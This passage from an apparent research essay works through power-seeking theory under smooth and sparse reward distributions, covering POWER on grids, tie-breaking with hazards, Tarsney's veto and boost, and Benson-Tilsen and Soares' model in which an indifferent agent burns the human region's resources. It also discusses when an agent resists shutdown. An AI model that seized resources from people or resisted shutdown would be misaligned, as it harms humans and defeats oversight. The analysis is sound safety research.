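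The argument requires the reward to have a slope. Under the exponential kernel, exp(−d/ℓ), the reward is continuous but so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. As ℓ grows, the reward's changes over separate stretches of the line become independent. In the limit, the state at +1 is best with probability 1/4, since the reward must rise between −1 and +1 and fall between +1 and +2. The agent then goes right about 60 per cent of the time. Adding more terminal states between +1 and +2 raises this share, but never above 70 per cent.

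Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein, who argued that the squared exponential kernel is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family instead. That family includes the exponential kernel at its rough end and the squared exponential as a limiting case. Any member of the family that gives the reward a slope leads to 50 per cent on this line.

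### Outcomes on a plane

On a plane, a very smooth reward is close to a constant plus a slope in one direction, with all directions equally likely. The agent goes to the outcome furthest in that direction, as it would under a linear reward with two features. The triangle of standard deviations has the same shape as the triangle on the map but is smaller by a factor of ℓ, so the map shows the angles that determine the agent's choice.

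Put A one unit west of the start, and put B and C one unit east of it, with B a distance h to the north and C the same distance to the south. Seen from A, the two eastern outcomes are separated by an angle of 2 arctan(h/2). In the smooth limit, the agent goes east with the following probabilities:

- 50 per cent if h is close to 0, since B and C are then almost in the same place.
- 65 per cent if h is 1.
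- 75 per cent if h is 2.
- 94 per cent if h is 10.

Smoothness doesn't always weaken the tendency to preserve options. When two outcomes lie in very different directions, smooth rewards favour keeping both available even more strongly than independent rewards do. This is because the alternative, A, lies between them, and a reward that slopes in one direction is rarely highest at a point in between.

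Having many terminal states on a branch affects the agent's choice much less if those states are not spread out. Suppose the eastern branch leads to a square room containing a 10-by-10 grid of terminal states, and A is opposite the middle of the nearest wall, at a distance equal to the room's width. The room spans an angle of 53 degrees from A, so the agent goes east 65 per cent of the time. With independent rewards, it would do so 99 per cent of the time.

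Similarly, in this limit, the POWER of a state one step from a set of terminal states is P/(2√(2π)ℓ), where P is the perimeter of the smallest convex shape that contains them. For a square room with sides a tenth of a length scale long, POWER is about 0.08 whether the room has terminal states only at its four corners or ten thousand spread across the floor.

In a space with more dimensions, more outcomes can be equally far from one another. The maximum is two on a line, three on a plane, and eleven in ten dimensions. If all the distances are equal, all the correlations are equal too, and the rewards are exchangeable. An agent choosing between one of eleven such outcomes and the other ten then chooses one of the ten with probability 10/11, whatever the length scale. How much of the original result still holds therefore depends on the number of ways outcomes can differ, as well as on smoothness.

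### A corridor cut into many states

The limit applies to outcomes that are much less than one length scale apart. Over longer distances the reward rises and falls, so extra outcomes can matter, but dividing the same space more finely still adds little.

If an agent can stop at either end of a corridor one length scale long, the average reward at the better end is 0.35. Letting it stop in the middle as well raises the average to 0.37. With independent rewards, going from two states to three would raise it from 0.56 to 0.85. Adding more stopping points to the corridor helps even less, because a smooth reward is nearly flat around a peak. If the available states are h apart, the nearest one to an interior peak is at most h/2 away, and its reward is below the peak by at most about h²/8 times the curvature there. With ten states per length scale ℓ and a fairly sharp peak of curvature 3/ℓ², the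 loss is less than 0.004 standard deviations.

For a longer corridor, a result known as Rice's formula limits how high the best reward is likely to be. It gives the average number of times that the reward rises through a level u. For the squared exponential kernel and a corridor of length L, this is

(L/(2πℓ)) exp(−u²/2).

If the reward exceeds u anywhere, it either starts above u or rises through u at some point. The probability that it exceeds u somewhere is therefore at most the probability that it starts above u plus the average number of upward crossings. For a corridor ten length scales long and a level of two standard deviations, these are 0.023 and 0.215, so the probability is at most 0.24. This bound covers every point of the corridor, so it holds however many states the corridor is divided into. If 1,000 states had independent rewards instead, the chance that none exceeded this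 level would be about one in ten billion.

Diebolt and Posse derive this kind of bound from Berman's 1988 results. Their version also covers rewards that vary faster in some places than in others. It accounts for the corridor's length by adding up the standard deviation of the reward's slope from one end to the other. Ten metres where the reward changes quickly can therefore add more to the total than a hundred metres where it hardly changes.

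How many independent states the corridor is equivalent to depends on the measure. The corridor is no more likely to contain a reward above two standard deviations than a set of about 12 independent states. Its best reward averages at most 1.71 standard deviations, about the same as the best of 14 independent states, while the best of 1,000 would average 3.24. If the agent can choose between the corridor and a single outcome with an unrelated reward, the single outcome is best at least 5.9 per cent of the time, so the corridor counts as no more than 16 independent outcomes. These limits hold however many states the corridor contains.

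The effective number of options grows with the size of the space measured in length scales, and it grows faster when the space has more dimensions. By a standard approximation for random surfaces, a square field ten length scales on each side has about a 25 per cent chance of containing a reward more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is about the same chance as 210 independent states would have. By the same measure, the corridor is equivalent to about 14 independent states. A smooth goal can therefore still leave an agent with a very large number of distinct options if it varies quickly or depends on many independent measurements.

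### Comparing two reward distributions

Exact probabilities are hard to calculate for more than a few outcomes, but two inequalities can settle which of two reward distributions makes a set of outcomes more valuable. Both use what probabilists call the intrinsic distance between two outcomes, which is the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards. *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) puts them in words:

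- Slepian's lemma: if two Gaussian processes have equal variances, the one with larger intrinsic distances has a stochastically larger maximum. This means that its maximum is at least as likely to exceed any given level.
- The Sudakov–Fernique inequality: the process with larger intrinsic distances has a larger expected maximum, even if the variances differ.

Here both processes have mean 0, and every intrinsic distance in one must be at least as large as the corresponding distance in the other.

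For a state one step from several terminal states, POWER is the expected maximum of their rewards. Increasing ℓ shrinks every intrinsic distance between the terminal states, so by the Sudakov–Fernique inequality it cannot raise the state's POWER. Moving the terminal states further apart increases these distances, so it cannot lower the state's POWER.

Smoothness reduces the value of choosing among neighbouring rooms, but it can increase the value of choosing between groups of rooms that are far apart. Suppose a far-sighted agent must alternate forever between two neighbouring rooms, and can choose either the pair at positions 0 and 1 or the pair at 10 and 11. With independent rewards, averaging over two rooms cancels some of the variation, and the POWER of having this choice is 0.40. At ℓ = 2, the rooms in each pair have similar rewards, so averaging cancels less, but the two pairs remain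 practically independent of each other. POWER therefore rises to 0.55.

Suppose the left branch has one outcome, A, whose reward is independent of all the rewards on the right. By Slepian's lemma, spreading out the right-hand outcomes makes their best reward stochastically larger, so the agent becomes at least as likely to go right. If A's reward is correlated with the others, the lemma applies to the differences between A's reward and each of theirs, each divided by its standard deviation. A is best when all these differences are positive. The correlation between two differences is the cosine of the angle between the two right-hand outcomes as seen from A. Moving the right-hand outcomes closer together in direction raises these correlations, which can't make A less likely to be best, however many outcomes there are.

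This explains the uneven decline on the line. With terminal states at −½, +½ and +4½, the angle at A widens from 60 to 75 degrees as ℓ increases to 1.5, then narrows towards 0.

### A small amount of roughness

Real goals could combine a smooth trend with small differences between individual outcomes. A person may want a robot near the loading bay and also have slight, unrelated preferences about exactly where it stands. Statisticians represent such differences by adding an independent random draw, called a nugget, to the reward at each point.

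Even a tiny nugget, an independent component in each state's reward, can undo the effect of smoothness. In the earlier example with terminal states at −1, +1 and +2, the agent goes right 50.1 per cent of the time when the length scale is 100. If independent draws supply 1 per cent of each reward's variance and the smooth part supplies the rest, that probability rises to 66 per cent, almost the figure for fully independent rewards. The smooth part typically differs by only 0.02 or 0.03 between the two sides, while the independent draws differ by about 0.14, so the draws determine almost every choice. At a length scale of 3, the smooth differences are much larger, and the same nugget raises the probability only from 54 to 55 per cent.

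A nugget, which is independent noise in each state's reward, also restores the advantage of having more states, because dividing a corridor into more states gives the agent more independent draws to choose from. The claim that refining the grid adds almost nothing therefore holds only if the reward stays smooth at the scale of the grid.

However, a small penalty can outweigh the benefit of choosing among such similar rewards, as in the earlier example with equal correlations. With a length scale of 100 and a 1 per cent nugget, a penalty of a fifth of a standard deviation for going right reduces the probability that the agent goes right from 66 to about 14 per cent.

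### Smooth rewards inferred from behaviour

Researchers have used Gaussian processes to model real rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from examples of its behaviour. Levine and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2011. Earlier work using the same statistical principle had assumed that reward was a weighted sum of features, but the Gaussian process allowed it to be a nonlinear function of them, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. Qiao and Beling's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) proposed a similar model for large or infinite state spaces, where it is impossible to estimate a separate reward for every state. A smooth model can be learned in these spaces because each observation also carries information about similar states.

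*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) describes a method that learns the kernel's parameters, including the length scale, from the demonstrations along with the rewards. In its evaluation, a linear reward needed fewer examples when suitable linear features were available, but the Gaussian process could work with much less informative features. Smoothness here is partly a modelling convenience, so the method's success is only modest evidence that the demonstrators' goals were smooth, and even weaker evidence about the goals of other agents.

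Unlike the corridor and plane examples, these methods measure distance by how similar the states' features are, not by physical position. Two rooms at opposite ends of a building are close together if they have similar features, and two adjacent rooms can be far apart if only one contains a charging point. In Levine and colleagues' method, a researcher chooses the features by hand, and that choice affects whether the model can represent the true reward at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) stacks Gaussian processes in layers so that the model learns its own features. The effective number of options on a branch then depends on a learned measure of similarity, so it can't be worked out from a floor plan alone.

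## Sparse goals

A smooth reward varies across the whole space of outcomes, but many simple goals single out a few states and give all the others the same reward. A maze-solving program might earn 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and a cleaning robot might lose a point only when it breaks a vase. Other goals are sparse because they depend on only a few features of the world. All of these goals have short descriptions, but they give an agent very different reasons to keep its options open.

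### One target or one hazard

Suppose a far-sighted agent can go left to a single terminal state or right to a choice among nine others. Its goal is to reach one of these ten states, picked at random, so it gets a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Going right is better for nine of the ten possible goals and worse for the other.

If the goal is to avoid that state, the agent gets 0 there and 1 anywhere else. For one hazard in ten, the hazard is on the left and the agent has to go right. In the other nine cases the agent is indifferent, because it can get 1 either by going left or by going right and choosing one of the eight safe states there. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it goes right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when it has a target.

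The two goals are equally simple. Each takes about 3.3 bits to name a state and one more to specify "reach" or "avoid", so a rule that favours short descriptions can't separate them. They differ in how many states would satisfy the agent. Suppose more generally that some number of the ten states, chosen at random, earn 1 and the rest earn 0:

| States that earn 1 | Right strictly better | Left strictly better | Indifferent | Goes right, with coin tosses |
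|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% |

With two terminal states on the left and eight on the right, a single hazard always leaves a safe state on each side. The agent is therefore indifferent between the sides wherever the hazard is, and no longer tends to preserve options. An agent with a single target would still go right 80 per cent of the time.

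All of this is consistent with the orbit theorems of Turner and colleagues, which ignore ties. In the first example, going right is strictly better for one hazard goal and going left is strictly better for none, so the theorem holds. Optimality probability, however, counts a tie in favour of both actions. Under a random hazard, going right is optimal with probability 1 and going left is optimal with probability 9/10. An action can therefore be optimal for every goal in a class even though it is better than the alternatives for hardly any of them. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes the extreme case, in which all final states have the same value and every policy is optimal.

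Very small penalties or preferences can break these ties. If going right carries a penalty of 0.01, an agent with a target still goes right nine times in ten, but an agent with a hazard goes left nine times in ten. If there is no penalty and the agent has slight, independent preferences among the ten states, an agent with a hazard also goes right nine times in ten, because eight of the nine safe states are usually on that side. The hazard alone determines the direction in only one case in ten, so predicting what such an agent will do requires knowing its minor preferences and penalties.

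If the left-hand state is shutdown and the hazard is one of the things that could happen after the agent survives, the agent can avoid the hazard equally well by shutting down or by surviving and being careful. Even a slight penalty for resisting would then make it accept shutdown. It has a strong reason to resist only if shutdown is itself the hazard.

The agent can't avoid a hazard along the way by choosing differently later. At the original fork, with its two halls, a single-hazard goal favours going right if the hazard is A or the left hall, and left if it is the right hall. The agent is indifferent for the other three possible hazards (B, C and the start).

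### A veto or a boost

The same contrast underlies Tarsney's fifth proposition, that no complete ranking of positions by power is right for every distribution of goals. The proof works for three or more outcomes, and the case of three is enough to show how it goes.

An agent must choose between two positions. In the first, which we can call the veto, it eliminates one outcome and each of the other two then has probability 1/2. In the second, the boost, it picks one outcome to receive probability 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each. The expected utilities are:

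| Agent's utilities | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other two | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other two | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that dislikes a single outcome uses the veto to eliminate it, because the boost would leave that outcome with probability 1/5. An agent that likes a single outcome prefers the boost, because vetoing one of the others would raise that outcome's probability only to 1/2. Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please".

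Drawing the special outcome at random makes each kind of goal symmetric across outcomes. Tarsney's conditions require full support, which neither distribution has, but we can fix this with a small change. With probability 99 per cent, we draw one of the goals in the table and move each utility inward from 0 or 1 by a random amount of up to 0.04. Otherwise, we draw all three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The inward moves never reverse a preference, because they change a gap by at most 0.08 and the smaller of the two gaps in the table is 0.1. Both distributions now meet all of Tarsney's conditions, and the agent chooses the veto at least 99 per cent of the time under one and the boost at least 99 per cent of the time under the other.

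A complete ranking has to place the veto above the boost, below it or level with it. The ranking is even weakly convergent only if, whenever it places one position at least as high as another, agents are at least as likely to choose the first. Placing the veto above the boost or level with it fails this condition for the hard-to-please agents, who are more likely to choose the boost, and placing it below fails for the easy-to-please agents, who are more likely to choose the veto.

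Tarsney considers one natural measure, which finds the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages the results. Over the eight sets that three outcomes can form, the veto scores 0.69 and the boost 0.65. This ranking is wrong for the hard-to-please agents, who do better with the boost. Any other formula would be wrong for one group or the other, because the two positions offer different kinds of control and the agent's goal determines which kind is useful.

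For goals between these extremes, the better option depends on the middle outcome's utility. If utilities are rescaled so that the worst outcome has 0, the best 1 and the middle one m, the veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better exactly when m is above 1/3. This happens two-thirds of the time if the three original utilities are independent uniform draws, half the time if they are independent exponential draws, and four-fifths of the time if they are exponential penalties.

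Tarsney thinks this incompleteness matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal. But agents differ greatly in how much risk they would take to gain it. An easy-to-please agent with the veto already expects a utility of 1, so it would accept no risk of its worst outcome to gain absolute power. A hard-to-please agent with the boost expects only 3/5, so it would accept any risk below 40 per cent.

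### A universe divided into regions

A goal can also be sparse because it ignores most of the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists one theorem that does not build on Turner's model, and that theorem concerns goals of this kind. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divided a universe into finitely many regions. Each region has a state, which changes according to what the agent does there. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and follows a strategy that maximizes the sum.

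At each step, the agent can divide its pool of resources among the regions or keep them in reserve. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns some resources to the pool, possibly more or fewer than it used. The agent can always do nothing. Resources include energy, matter, machines and techniques. Regions affect one another only through the pool.

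The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if every action in it returns at least the resources it used and some action produces new ones. They prove three theorems about such plans:

- Theorem 1: if the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch there, then some optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
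- Theorem 2: if those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 3: the same holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

Theorem 1 only establishes a tie, like the ties in the hazard example, and Theorem 2 breaks it. A strategy that takes nothing from the region can do no better than the best result available elsewhere without the region's resources. A strategy that takes those resources does better elsewhere and loses nothing in the region, so no strategy that leaves the region alone can be optimal.

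This argument covers every utility function that satisfies the conditions, whereas an orbit theorem counts goals. How many goals satisfy the conditions depends on how sparse goals are. If each region's weight in the utility function is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that the function ignores any particular region is zero. That probability rises to 97 per cent if the function depends on only three regions out of 100, chosen at random.

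Theorem 2 guarantees only that the agent takes some resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy model, the Bit Universe, to show that it may take almost all of them. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

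Suppose the agent gives no weight to the region where humans live and positive weight to every other region. If the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in the human region. If two bits were left there and a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of them and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned bits outside the human region to get enough energy, and it could have used the human region's bits instead.

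An agent that avoids a single hazard is indifferent among safe states, so it rarely gains from extra options. But an agent that is indifferent to a region has no reason to protect it, and its goals elsewhere can give it a reason to use what the region contains.

### Demand for resources and the cost of taking them

A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* pointed out that a toy model can't prove the instrumental convergence hypothesis and asked how sensitive the result was to changes in the model. They expected instrumental convergence to appear in many such models. In this model, the result depends heavily on the agent having a use for more resources.

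If the agent only wants one particular bit to be 1, it needs at most one unit of energy, or none if the bit is already 1, and has no use for the rest of the human region. The Bit Universe rules out such modest goals by rewarding every additional 1 and supplying plenty of zeros to convert. An agent with a modest goal could still want more resources if they made success more likely, but this model is deterministic.

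The agent's choice also depends on how much energy extraction takes. Suppose that extracting a bit from the human region uses c units of energy, so that burning it yields a net 1 − c. An indifferent agent that can use the energy will still burn the region if c is below 1, but will leave it alone if c is above 1. Now suppose that burning the region also takes a fixed 50 units, perhaps to overcome the occupants' resistance. If c is zero, the agent will leave a region of 40 bits alone but burn one of 100 bits.

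The definition of a cheap lunch allows actions to use resources, but only if each action returns everything it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which later return the energy put into them. Strictly, this example doesn't meet their definition, because tying up energy for years could prevent the agent from using it elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the effort needed to seize resources in the real world is unlikely to protect humanity. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter, and humans have found it easy to extract a surplus. This supports the claim that the resources are worth having, but it doesn't show how much effort an agent would need to take them from people who object. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with humans if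 it gained more by trade than by force, but they doubt that this would be true of an agent much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

They also reject the reply that a powerful agent would leave Earth alone because far more energy is available elsewhere. They argue that the agent could take both. This is correct in their model, because the agent acts in every region at every step and only the final state counts. If the agent could act in only one region at a time and cared about delay, it would have a reason to go to richer regions first and leave Earth until later, or ignore it.

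### Some value on every region

Giving the human region a positive weight changes what the agent does there, but the agent won't leave the region exactly as it was, whatever the weight. It burns a 1 only if the energy can produce a 1 in a region with a higher weight. With an extraction cost of c, the weight elsewhere must exceed the human region's weight divided by 1 − c, so if c is half a unit, it must be more than twice as high. Zeros are less safe, because if the region contained two, the agent could burn one and turn the other into a 1. An optimal strategy therefore leaves at most one 0 there.

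Thorstad finds the results for indifferent agents unsurprising, comparing how such an agent treats humanity to how a person treats coffee beans when grinding them. For agents that do care, Thorstad points out that the designers set the weights and could easily give the human region a large one, so that the agent would move resources into it. Thorstad suggests other ways to prevent extreme trade-offs, including bounded utilities and giving priority to worse-off regions.

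The form of the utility function makes a large difference. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between the human region and another region that it weights ten times as heavily. The human region gets nothing if utility is proportional to the resources in each region, but about nine units if utility grows with the logarithm of the resources. A small positive weight can therefore partly protect a region, but only if the agent values the first few units there much more than later ones.

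A goal that puts a large weight on the right region can still fail if the agent measures the wrong things there. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) considered a human who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose goal includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for the same limited resources. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that its goal omits ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes.

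One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The best balance gives each a score of 5, for a total of 20. If the scores can't fall below zero and the system maximizes only the sum of the first two, it raises those to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

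This result depends on the attributes competing. If reducing diversity freed no resources for revenue or engagement, the system would gain nothing by reducing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the agent has to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values and values the rest as the human does. In practice, it is hard to enforce that constraint for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

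A goal that includes every attribute can still get the trade-offs between them wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that want more of everything humans want but may weigh the attributes differently. Such an agent moves towards a state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Any such state is the best one for some goal that values every attribute. In one example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it prefers to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

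How bad the result can be depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. The agent's best state can be the worst one for humans only if there is a possible state such that no other possible state is better than it on every attribute or worse than it on every attribute, a condition Cross and colleagues consider unnatural. Less extreme losses are possible much more often. Their theorem shows that such harmful goals exist but not how common they are, because the model includes no probability distribution over the agent's goals.

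## Simulated and trained agents

All the probabilities above come from proofs or calculations about ideal agents. Researchers have also sampled reward functions by computer, solved for the best behaviour under each one, and trained agents on rewards chosen at random. None of these studies varied how smooth the rewards were and measured whether agents kept more options open, so they provide only indirect evidence about smooth rewards.

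Many goals fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well but can lead to different choices in situations that training never covered. If goals are smooth, what an agent learned about familiar states affects its choice among unfamiliar ones, and sometimes reverses it.

### POWER on gridworlds

Researchers at Gladstone AI computed POWER for agents moving around grids. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy for each sampled reward function, and averaged the results. They did not vary the correlation between cells' rewards.

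On a three-by-three grid, the agent had more POWER at the centre than in a corner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent with a discount rate of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. With a discount rate of 0.99, the agent had the most POWER in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which no goal was far away. A larger grid of 220 cells showed the same shift from local junctions to central positions.

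The pattern for short-sighted agents does not require rewards to be independent across cells. When the discount rate is close to 0, POWER is the expected best reward among the cells the agent can occupy next. An agent that can stay put or step in four directions has five such cells at the centre of the small grid, four at an edge and three in a corner. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is therefore 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4 respectively.

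With very smooth Gaussian rewards, POWER is proportional to the perimeter of the smallest convex shape around the cells the agent can reach in its next step, including by staying put. Positions rank in the same order as under independent Gaussian rewards, but the corner has only 60 per cent of the centre's POWER, compared with 73 per cent under independent rewards. A straight stretch of corridor and a bend each offer three cells and so have equal POWER under independent rewards, but with smooth rewards the straight stretch has 17 per cent more because its cells are more spread out.

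The same researchers also placed a human and a more capable AI on one grid. On average, the two agents tended to compete for useful states even when their final goals did not conflict. Correlation between the two agents' rewards measures how similarly the human and the AI value the same cell, not how similarly one agent values neighbouring cells. In these experiments, each agent's rewards were independent from cell to cell.

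### Optimal policies and random policies

In *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) compared policies that are optimal for some reward function with random policies. They generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states, four actions per state and a discount rate of 0.9. Taking the same action in the same state always led to the same next state, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was (a self-loop). For half of the environments, they computed an optimal policy for a sampled reward function. For the other half, they used random policies. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart without seeing the rewards.

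The number of self-loops best distinguished optimal policies from random ones, followed by the number of exits from the states that the policy visited. Optimal policies took fewer self-loops and passed through states with more exits. Xu and colleagues concluded, with what they called weak confidence, that optimal policies tend to preserve options. However, the random policies used for comparison take a self-loop in at least a quarter of states. The result shows that having a goal makes an agent less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't give the probability that the agent prefers the larger of two branches.

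The study varied how sparse the rewards were, but not how similar they were between states. In the dense version, each of the 40 transitions (a state, an action and its result) had an independent reward between −1 and 1. In the sparse version, the computer picked a number from 1 to 40, gave that many transitions random rewards and set the rest to 0. The two versions led to nearly the same policies, and the classifiers could not separate them. This is a weak test of sparse goals, because on average about half the transitions had a reward, and only one draw in ten had four or fewer rewarded transitions. Both versions treat all transitions alike, so neither makes rewards more similar for neighbouring transitions than for distant ones.

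When Xu and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random, the tendency seemed to vanish. Across 10,000 reward functions, no policy came up more than three times, and making rewards sparser didn't change this. But the test could have missed a strong tendency. If these environments had ten states with four actions each, there were about a million possible policies, and one that was 100 times as likely as the average would have come up only about once.

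A follow-up, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, used trained agents in Taxi, a standard test environment where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger. It trained 100 policies for 1,000 episodes each, 50 with random rewards on terminal states only and 50 with an independent random reward on every transition. Classifiers could usually distinguish the two groups, so sparse rewards had a detectable effect on what the agents learned.

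That mark may not be a preference for keeping options open. The experiment gave the agents the same number of training episodes but did not control for how well they learned their goals, and an agent that is rarely rewarded may have learned less. The classifier also became less reliable on agents trained for much longer than those in its training examples. Its goal-directedness ratings for agents trained on Taxi's normal reward rose until about 10,000 episodes, then fell.

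The same method failed in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agent practically never returns to exactly the same state, and a separate random reward for each state is effectively noise. The follow-up suggests dividing the states into a finite number of cells. A smooth random reward would also solve the problem, because the agent could apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

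### One auxiliary goal in place of many

Other work uses random goals to make agents more cautious. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells. Its designers also want it to leave green patterns alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them.

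The method subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well the agent could pursue some auxiliary goal. With one auxiliary goal, the agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|,

where Q is the best value attainable for the auxiliary goal after the action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An earlier version, for small gridworlds, used many randomly generated reward functions. SafeLife has billions of states, and learning to pursue such rewards there would take far too much experience.

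Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They compared it with a simpler auxiliary reward, a random projection of a lower-resolution view. The following figures show the damage to green patterns as a share of the damage done by an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty:

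| Task | Learned auxiliary reward | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | no better than an unpenalised agent trained with another algorithm |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about 100% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | slightly worse than the learned reward |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

Turner and colleagues suggest that one auxiliary goal could work because the best attainable value of a state is strongly correlated across reward functions. Destroying a pattern would then harm most goals at once, so one goal could stand in for many. The correlation would also help explain why agents with different goals value the same states.

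The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from others. Auxiliary rewards built from more than one number were harder to learn and tended to allow more side effects, so the learned reward may have succeeded partly because an agent could learn to pursue it. The experiment also didn't vary the correlation between rewards across states in a controlled way. Both auxiliary rewards are functions of what the agent sees, so similar views tend to earn similar rewards under either. Because the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, the results don't show whether an unpenalised agent would seek more options.

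### Choosing practice rewards

Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent on experience without rewards, before anyone has chosen its task. The agent then receives a reward function and has to act on it at once. Researchers therefore need a distribution of practice rewards, much as the power-seeking theorems require a distribution over goals.

The standard choice is a randomly weighted sum of learned features, with every direction of the weight vector equally likely. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, showed that this works badly when there are many features. The average variance in reward between policies is

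(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d,

where d is the number of features and each λ measures how much the policies differ along one direction. Suppose there are 100 features, but the agent's behaviour can affect only five directions, each with variance 1. A random goal then separates the policies with a variance of only 0.05, because most of its weight falls on things the agent can't change.

An ideal agent would choose the same policy however small the differences in reward were, but a learning algorithm has to detect them through noise and may fail. Bendib and colleagues replaced the random weights in practice goals with weights taken from recorded behaviour, so each goal rewards features that some recorded path accumulated. Performance on new tasks rose by an average of 20 per cent. This procedure favours goals that resemble the recorded behaviour, so if the recordings rarely include shutdown, few practice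 goals will reward it.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that real tasks may also fall outside the set of weighted sums. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) used a broader mixture of practice rewards in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. One third were for reaching a single state, one third were random linear functions that ignored some of the state's measurements, and one third came from random neural networks. They describe the single-state rewards as high-frequency, the linear ones as low-frequency, and the neural network ones as in between.

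Their agents scored 57 out of 100 across a set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 24 and 18 for two methods limited to linear rewards. The methods also differed in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to the practice rewards. In a cleaner comparison, they kept the method and training budget fixed and trained agents on every combination of the three reward families. Agents trained on all three had the highest total score. This comes closest to an experiment on smoothness, but it measured success on assigned tasks, not whether the agents kept options open.

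*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) gives an explicitly smooth prior over rewards, along with independent and sparse ones. The paper is theoretical and has no trained agents, but we can apply its priors to the far-sighted fork.

Ollivier's independent prior, called white noise, makes the variance of a state's reward inversely proportional to how often the state appears in the data. The rewards are therefore identically distributed only if all states appear equally often. If A appears a tenth as often as B or C, its reward has ten times the variance. The probability of going right then falls from 67 to 57 per cent, because a rare state is more likely to be the best or the worst.

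The smooth prior makes a reward function less likely the more its value changes from one recorded step to the next. A second term, with weight α, keeps the overall level of the rewards bounded. Distance depends on how the agent moves, so two rooms on either side of a wall can have very different rewards if the route between them is long. At the fork, B and C are two steps apart, while A is four steps from each. If the data cover all five passages equally often and α is close to 0, the agent goes right 62 per cent of the time.

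Ollivier also analyses an agent that can learn only one number about its goal. If the agent is patient and can reach any state, its best strategy under any Gaussian prior, including smooth ones, is to compare the rewards of two particular states and go to the better one. Smoothness affects only which two states it compares. It favours a pair far apart, because comparing nearby states would reveal little. The agent would lose nothing if every other state became unreachable, but losing access to either of the two would leave it with no choice.

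The sparse prior places random positive or negative rewards on a few randomly chosen states. With suitable scaling, it approaches white noise as the number of rewarded states grows. Ollivier's *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proves that the same features are best for single targets, scattered sparse rewards and dense Gaussian rewards if the agent stays close to a reference policy. The proof concerns what information about a goal an agent should store, and agents that store the same information can still prefer different branches, as in the earlier comparison of a single target with a single hazard.

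### Training processes that can be redirected

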